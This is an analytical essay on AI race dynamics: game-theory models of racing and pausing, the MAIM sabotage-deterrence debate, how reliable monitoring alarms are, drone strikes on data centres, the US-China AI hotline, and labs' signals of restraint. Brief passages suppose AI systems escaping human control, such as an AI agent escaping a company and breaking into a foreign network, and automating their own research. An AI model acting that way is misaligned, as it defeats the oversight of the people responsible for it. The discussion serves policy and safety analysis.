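Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a race between two firms, each of which advances until it chooses to stop permanently. Further progress raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends the industry. In one version, if a firm's progress raises its profits by 5% a year, it wants to stop once the annual risk reaches 5%, provided its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at that level of risk. Neither fears being left behind, because once one stops, the other prefers to stop too.

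This result depends on gradual progress. In Tan's model, a single deployment decides the outcome, so a rival has no time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide if AI systems improve in visible steps and the danger grows with each, while Tan's is more realistic if one secret training run could suddenly produce a superintelligence.

Slow detection can undo the agreement to stop even when progress is gradual. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the risk continues because the rival is still advancing. If detection takes long enough, racing forever is each firm's best response to a rival that keeps racing, and disaster is certain.

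### How costly must losing control be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a model to estimate how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before two states paused. Each state can race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins, and pausing carries none. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, so a state that loses the race gets 1 − *W* if there is no catastrophe.

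Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), σ the amount of technological uncertainty, and *r* the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. With *B* equal to (1 − *s*)/σ, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *rW*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1

and pauses even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ *srW*(e^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1

The table applies these formulas to several cases. *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1 unless the row gives another value.

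| State | Cost needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Evenly matched, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two evenly matched states will race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a coordination game, in which each does best to match the other's choice, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. In an unequal race, fear may restrain only one side. If catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses, but the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a better chance of overtaking.

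The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one state always wins, so σ works only as the inverse of decisiveness. A chance that superintelligence is impossible would reduce the expected prize and the expected catastrophe in the same proportion, so it wouldn't change these thresholds unless racing were expensive. The model also treats the size of the lead as known. The paper suggests uncertainty about who is ahead would favour a pause, but leaves this for future work.

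Another limitation is that a pausing state can still win. If both states pause, one of them builds a safe superintelligence, so a "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Suppose instead that a mutual pause meant neither state built a superintelligence, and that a state that raced alone always succeeded. If states valued the mutual pause halfway between winning and losing, the cost needed to keep evenly matched states from racing would rise from 1.6 to 2.3.

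The paper argues that these conditions may be getting closer, citing public letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but *C* measures the catastrophe relative to the prize. If governments have also come to expect more from winning, *C* may not have risen.

### Slowing down to the pace of safety research

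Developers can also slow down without stopping. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI progress so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether two profit-seeking firms would restrain their race without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β as its rival does. The hazard λ summarises the risk the firms face if they race.

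Racing together raises both firms' profits at rate α − β, while keeping pace with safety research raises them at only *g*(α − β). If λ is below the difference between these rates, (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing isn't stable, because racing is worth more despite the danger. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, perpetual racing isn't stable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. If λ is between these two thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable.

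For example, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Firms race if the annual hazard is below 5%, may race or pace if it is between 5% and 10%, and can sustain pacing but not perpetual racing if it is above 10%. If safety research moves at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. Faster safety research therefore encourages restraint in this model, whereas safer technology can encourage early deployment in Stafford and colleagues' model.

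A leading firm can reduce the danger alone because its system determines the risk until its rival catches up. If the firms are level, slowing down alone achieves nothing, since the other immediately takes the lead. Level firms are therefore in a position close to that of Tan's players, and restraint helps only if it is mutual.

Restraint also becomes harder if firms delay it too long. Systems that are ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause. If they are far ahead, waiting for the research to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued risk, so even firms that would have held back earlier prefer to race.

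Hidden progress weakens restraint at intermediate levels of risk. If rivals see a new capability only after six months, and doing safety research halves a firm's speed, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before anyone responds. Restraint survives at these risk levels only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is above the upper cutoff, restraint can survive any delay, because secret racing is too dangerous even for the firm doing it.

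### When rivals disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk in the same way, and list differing perceptions as a limitation. A threshold from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows why this matters. If catastrophe is *n* times as bad as winning is good, a developer prefers to hold back alongside its rival when it puts the chance of catastrophe above 1/(1 + *n*). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

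According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Leaders may also value winning differently. A commenter on the post points out that winning could be worth far more to a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death.

Suppose both developers think catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning, but one developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 5%. The pessimist would hold back if its rival did, but the optimist would build either way. Knowing this, the pessimist builds too, because in this model holding back alone means being dominated if the rival's system works. Both would still prefer a mutual pause to a race, but the optimist would break the pause if it faced no consequences for doing so.

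If the danger is high enough, it can be worthwhile for a firm to stop racing first to see whether its rival follows, even if the rival is probably reckless. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing leads to disaster after one period on average, and a rival takes two periods on average to notice that a firm has stopped. Their formulas imply that stopping first is worthwhile if the firm sees at least a 17% chance that its rival is the kind that would follow.

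Executives' public statements don't show which game they think they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. To tell which game it is, we would need to know whether a developer would keep to the pause once its rivals had stopped.

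Disagreement about who is safer can make fear counterproductive. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra value a developer sees in deploying first because it thinks its rival's system would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the last row of the earlier table, the developer puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, so it deploys more readily as the catastrophe gets worse. Both developers can reason this way, although they can't both be right. Tan sees the same reasoning in the public arguments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have made for staying in the race.

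The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will judge the risk low enough to build regardless. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that even when developers agree about the risk, splitting the same resources among more of them shifts spending from safety to speed.

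A rival's warnings may do little to persuade a developer that doesn't fear its own system, since a rival that wants others to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The developer may still hold back if it fears how its rivals would respond.

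## Could the threat of sabotage deter a superintelligence project?

A government that doesn't fear its own AI might still hold back if it expected rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threat could plausibly slow a project and make its riskiest methods less attractive. It is much less likely to stop a state that badly wants superintelligence, because rivals would struggle to tell when to strike and a strike would probably only delay the project.

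### How the standoff is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, putting every other state at risk, or keep control and dominate the others. Either danger would make rivals want to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that foresees this has less reason to start.

The threat of sabotage is mainly deterrence by denial, since the developer expects to lose its project. Sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be preventive, unlike retaliation under mutual assured destruction, which follows an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to escalate in steps.

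| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Hacking developers' phones and workplace messages |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, or the numerical weights that make up a model |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling systems or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

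They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage.

The proposal also includes measures to stop the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from smugglers, and allow inspections so that rivals could spare ordinary AI services. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable.

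Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fortification would work. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it would give states time to set up better ways of checking on each other.

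In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter on their essay defends it as both, arguing that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage now and that states should keep them that way. These two claims need different evidence, because states might sabotage each other's projects even if doing so made everyone less safe.

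### What would count as crossing the line?

The main red line Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of advances would take a year.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this line comes too late, because a project with fully automated research might be a short step from a decisive weapon. The line is also blurred, because automation increases gradually. A developer can approach it in steps that are each too small to justify an attack ("salami slicing"). Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages may already be visible in the engineering work of AI coding agents. If so, developers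 have taken the first steps without provoking any publicly known sabotage.

Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would also be hard. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training by giving it tools. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from outside the project.

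Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Rivals could reduce the ambiguity by talking, or use mild sabotage to show that a project had gone too far.

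The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. A national blackout is obvious to everyone, so only the response is uncertain, whereas governments could disagree about whether a recursion had begun. Rivals may also have left the grid alone because they had little to gain from attacking it in peacetime. Vague American commitments failed to deter attackers in Korea and Iraq, who had a lot to gain.

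Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could more easily see when that line was crossed, but enforcing it would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states could adopt earlier lines once they had inspections to support them.

### Could a rival see it happen?

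Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the things governments can most easily count, chips, computing power and data centres, are poor measures of progress because a project may leap ahead with a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than comparable American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, which suggests that American intelligence had given little warning.

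A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and the United States fails to respond in time.

Spies also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. He thinks Chinese spies have an easier job than American ones, because American labs are poorly secured while Chinese firms have close ties to a state with strong counterintelligence. American analysts can at least study the models that Chinese firms release openly.

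The threat of sabotage also gives a strong project a reason to look weak, so rivals would have reason to doubt reports that its progress is modest. Arnold expects governments to spread false information for this purpose, perhaps with the help of AI.

More intensive spying could make things worse, since a spy with enough access to detect a recursion may also be able to steal the model. The developer can't easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor the project or copy the model. In the reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stealing a model counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals.

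Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is fair, since frightened governments might attack on bad evidence even without the doctrine. But MAIM also encourages governments to prepare attacks and announce that they are willing to use them, so it makes the race safer only if their information also improves.

### How reliable must an alarm be?

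Even a fairly good monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of monitored projects have crossed the red line. An intelligence agency correctly flags 80% of them, but it also flags 10% of the projects that haven't crossed it. For every 1,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Did not cross it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
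| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because 19 out of 20 projects haven't crossed the line. To make half of the alarms true, the agency would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

Whether a government should strike on a 30% chance depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *M* be the cost of striking a project that hasn't crossed the line, including any retaliation. Let *L* be the extra loss from waiting, compared with striking, if the project has crossed it. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is true, striking is better on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, or

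*p* > *M* / (*M* + *L*)

If *M* and *L* are both 10, the threshold is 50% and the government should wait. If *L* is 40 instead, the threshold falls to 20% and striking looks worthwhile, even though the alarm is probably false. For alarms this reliable, the decision changes when the loss from waiting is about 2.4 times the harm from a mistaken strike.

If a second, independent source also raised an alarm, the chance that the project had crossed the line would rise to 77%. But two agencies that misread the same shipment of chips are not independent, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

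When *L* is 40 and *M* is 10, striking after the first alarm gains the government 4.8 on average compared with never striking. If it waits for an independent second report and strikes only if that is also an alarm, it gains 8.8. With these values, waiting is better unless the government thinks a real project has more than about a 42% chance of becoming unstoppable in the meantime.

Whether MAIM would be stable therefore depends heavily on the speed of a recursion. If a recursion takes a year, as Hendrycks and Khoja think plausible, governments can check an alarm before acting. If it could take days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, they may feel forced to act on the first report. Arnold warns that each side might then attack for fear of being attacked, as players did in the first-strike game.

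### Would sabotage stop the project or only delay it?

Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across sites that use different equipment, and operators could cut the power before an attack reached most of the chips.

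Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players represent governments and other actors in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other and slowed each other's progress, but he had not seen a game in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results also depend on how much damage the organisers think an attack would do.

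The threat of delay might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. But a state that goes ahead has a chance of success.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, building it costs 10, and stopping is worth nothing. If sabotage has an 80% chance of ending the project, building is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would need more than a 90% chance of success to deter it. If sabotage can only delay the project, and this lowers the value of superintelligence to 60, building is still worth 60 − 10 = 50. Rivals would then have to threaten further punishment that would cost the state more than 50, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis warns that this would replace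 deterrence by denial with a more dangerous form of deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could stop more than this. Frontier projects need expensive hardware that is hard to hide or bury, and states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence. A state might choose a safer method if its rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. Protecting the project would take money and time, and a state that continued despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

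The argument for using sabotage to buy time is more convincing than the claim that it would prevent superintelligence. Slowing a project gives safety research more time to catch up, which makes restraint easier in some of the race models. But if two states sabotage each other equally, neither gains on the other and both still have a reason to race. Covert tampering could also make a developer's model less reliable than the developer thinks.

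### What have attacks on data centres shown?

Data centres have already been physically attacked. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the disruption was limited and local. Six months later AWS still could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, though Mint's *Decoded* reports that most customers had resumed work elsewhere.

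In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. The damage shut down all three of its supercomputers indefinitely, according to an investigation summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*. The sites drew in outside air for cooling, and it carried soot into the servers. The investigation estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to six months, and that replacing the damaged Nvidia chips would take years because of sanctions. Ukraine later struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Mint describes the long-term effect on Russian AI as uncertain.

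Neither campaign tested MAIM. The attacks took place during wars, and neither Iran nor Ukraine is known to have been trying to prevent superintelligence. In *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

The attacks provide some evidence about physical damage. Drones can disable a large data centre without destroying the building, and how long the outage lasts depends heavily on whether the owner has other sites and can buy new chips. Yandex had trouble replacing its chips, while most AWS customers could move to another region. A leading American project would probably be more like AWS, so a few successful strikes might delay it much less than the attacks delayed Yandex.

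The attacks may also make it harder to persuade states to leave data centres exposed. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the United Arab Emirates is considering underground sites. A site built underground to survive an ordinary war would look the same to a rival as one built to protect a secret superintelligence project.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

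Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a victim could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

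This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of ambiguous red lines. They cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. If such a threat deters attacks on the power grid, it should also deter attacks on the power plants that supply a superintelligence project. An overt attack of that kind is one of the steps MAIM relies on.

Leaders might also doubt that the danger justified an attack. Governments currently treat training AI as legitimate and bombing data centres as outrageous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an apparently harmless activity, especially while many policymakers think superintelligence is science fiction. They accept that leaders might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

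Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They note that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a bid for total power. Their argument makes espionage and covert sabotage credible, but it is weaker support for the claim that a president would approve a missile strike, because agencies prepare many attacks that leaders never order.

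Covert sabotage is easier to carry out because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja correctly point out that denial doesn't require attribution, since sabotage can ruin a project even if the victim never identifies the saboteur. But training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a developer might blame a software bug and try again. If it doesn't know that a rival intervened, it learns nothing about the rival's resolve. A saboteur must therefore choose between hiding its role to avoid retaliation and revealing it to make its next threat more credible.

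A state could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could instead threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements. The strategy would give China more reason to sabotage the project before the fortifications were finished.

### Would a state that held back be safe?

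A threat changes a state's behaviour only if holding back makes an attack less likely. In the earlier example, suppose rivals strike every project that raises an alarm, and a project loses 50 if it is struck. A project that has crossed the line can expect to lose 0.8 × 50 = 40, and one that hasn't can expect to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5. The threat therefore reduces the value of crossing the line, relative to holding back, by 35. If the false alarm rate rose to 40%, the reduction would be only 20, because projects that hadn't crossed the line would be struck more often.

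False alarms are more likely when a state has several rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project too dangerous. If three rivals each independently misjudge 10% of restrained projects as too dangerous, a restrained project has about a 27% chance of alarming at least one of them. Rivals may also apply different standards. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

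Very high stakes can remove the protection. In the monitoring example, a project that raises no alarm still has a 1.2% chance of having crossed the line. A government would strike it anyway if the loss from waiting were more than about 85 times the harm from a mistaken strike. A leader who believed that a rival's superintelligence would mean national extinction might think the loss was that large.

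A state is also more willing to stop if its rivals will stop too, so reassurance can partly make up for sabotage that is less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, where superintelligence was worth 100, sabotage needed more than a 90% chance of success to deter a state that would get nothing by stopping. If stopping guaranteed that its rival would also stop, and the state valued that outcome at 30, a 60% chance would be enough.

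Hendrycks and colleagues rely on inspections to provide this reassurance and argue that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis objects that this is circular. Rivals need inspections to know when a project has crossed the line, but they can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing they can't see. They could demand inspections by threatening other targets instead, but states would have good reason to resist what looks like blackmail.

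The problem may not be entirely circular, because ordinary spying provides some information and a state may accept limited inspections to avoid a mistaken attack. But rivals most want to inspect a state that is comfortably ahead, and that state has the least to gain from opening its project.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

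Before the US and China agreed to set up an AI hotline, officials discussed using it to report rogue AI systems anywhere in the world. A government could also use it to explain that one of its autonomous systems had done something that might look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. But VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that when the two governments announced the hotline, they did not define an incident or say which agencies would run it. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

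A working communication channel would probably help most with accidents. If an AI agent escapes from an American company and breaks into a Chinese network, both governments benefit from knowing that nobody ordered an attack. China might still doubt an American denial, since a deliberate attacker could say the same thing. A prompt warning with enough technical detail for China to stop the agent would be easier to believe.

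The channel would be less useful for enforcing a red line. A government could deny that it was secretly automating its AI research, but the denial would not be informative, because a government that was doing so could deny it just as easily. The two governments have not publicly agreed which projects would justify sabotage. Trump also said in September that the United States was far ahead of China in AI and so would not share its advances.

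Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both militaries follow this rule, a person could check a suspected attack before responding. The agreement doesn't limit how powerful either country's AI can become.

The US-China military hotline is a discouraging precedent. China suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication, but the Pentagon announced no specific agreement. Either government might close an AI channel in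 the same way, leaving it unavailable in a crisis, when it was most needed.

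## Can a developer prove its strength or its restraint?

A developer can prove that it is at least as capable as its best public model, but it can't easily prove that it has nothing stronger in reserve. Restraint is harder to prove, because rivals need to know what the company isn't doing internally. A slowdown is convincing only if it means giving up more than a developer bent on winning would, and if outsiders can check that it is real. The slowdowns that AI companies announced in 2026 were hard to check, and the best-known one may have involved too little sacrifice to reveal much.

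### Why the first step must be neither too small nor too large

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how two states that distrust each other could build trust. Each state is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. If the other state cooperates, a benign state prefers to cooperate too, while a hostile one prefers to take advantage. The states meet twice, and each can learn from the first round what to expect in the second. In these terms, a benign AI developer would slow down if its rivals did, and a hostile one would use their slowdown to get ahead.

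Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a game played for money. These were the payoffs in the second round:

| Player's type | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $1 | $0.67 | $0 | $0.33 |
| Hostile | $0.67 | $1 | $0 | $0.33 |

First-round payoffs were the second-round payoffs multiplied by α. When α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second.

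Suppose each player believes there is a one in three chance that the other is benign. Benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, so anyone who cooperates earns the other's trust. Two benign players then cooperate again, and all other pairs defect in the second round. A hostile player could instead pretend to be benign by cooperating first, then exploit a trusting partner. The next table shows what each type can expect to earn over both rounds if the other player follows the original pattern.

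| α | Benign, cooperates first | Benign, defects first | Hostile, cooperates first | Hostile, defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.62 | $0.42 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| 1 | $0.89 | $0.78 | $0.78 | $0.89 |
| 3 | $1.56 | $1.67 | $1.22 | $2.00 |

When α is 0.2, a hostile player does better by pretending to be benign, so cooperation doesn't show that a player is benign. When α is 3, even a benign player defects, because it would lose too much if it were exploited in the first round. Only an α of 1 makes it best for both types to reveal themselves.

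Pretending costs a hostile player α × $0.33 in the first round, whatever the other player does. It gains $0.67 in the second round if the other player is benign. If *t* is the chance that the other player is benign, a hostile player gains on average by pretending whenever α is below 2*t*. By a similar calculation, benign players will risk cooperating as long as α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any stakes once *t* reaches one half.

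With *t* at one third, the types separate when α is between 0.67 and 2, but with *t* at 10%, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But the range narrows as trust falls, so distrustful rivals must judge the size of that step much more precisely.

### How well the signals worked on people

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random, told each player their own type, and set the chance that the other was benign at one third, one half or two thirds. It also chose α from six values between 0.2 and 2. Between the first and second rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned $0.50 if they were right.

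Costlier signals were more informative, as the model predicts. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when α was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2. Players also trusted each other more after seeing a costlier signal. But benign players were less willing to cooperate first when the stakes were high, so two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate.

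Benign pairs still cooperated much less than predicted. For 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, when α was 0.6. Even with high trust, it never exceeded 54%. With low trust, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes, although under Kydd's theory distrust shouldn't prevent reassurance.

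Many players seem to have been too pessimistic. Benign players defected 43.4% of the time when cooperating first would have earned them more, given how others actually played. With high trust and α at 0.6, defecting first earned them $0.65 on average, compared with $0.91 for cooperating. In the conditions where the signals should have worked best, benign players who defected first guessed others' types correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Practice made little difference.

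Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced policymakers might follow the model more closely than students. But the students had a large advantage because they always saw the other player's first move, while AI developers often can't tell whether a rival has cooperated at all.

### What a developer can show of its strength

Developers may exaggerate their strength to attract investors, customers and staff, or hide it from competitors and from governments that might sabotage them. Even an honest disclosure can make a close race more dangerous.

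Releasing a model is good evidence of a developer's strength because rivals can test it themselves, but it shows only the minimum the developer can do. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev essay critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public products in those months would have underestimated it.

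Test results can cover unreleased models too, but the developer usually decides what to publish. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. From scores on well-specified tests, they concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said this evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research, which is the motive for secrecy that Fearon described.

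According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure of progress and published the results: the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model has been through pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) but not the later stages. Using the same measure every year gives a developer less room to pick flattering tests. However, it misses whatever the later stages add, and a developer could leave out its newest model. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

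Large purchases of computing power are hard to fake. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company with weak models would struggle to finance commitments that large. But outsiders can learn little from them about the quality of a developer's algorithms.

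A claim of strength is more believable when it obliges the developer to give something up. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Its safety framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. A company that made the same claim only to look impressive would also have had to accept a delay. However, OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough, so it had some control over how long the delay lasted.

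### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have mostly promised restraint in published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The promise could have been a costly signal, because it applied regardless of what rivals did. By dropping it, Anthropic showed that a company can rewrite its policy before keeping a promise becomes expensive, which gives rivals a reason to discount other companies' frameworks too.

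Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Rivals can't observe what a company believes, so they can't check whether this condition has been met.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could therefore lower its standards towards those of the least careful developer.

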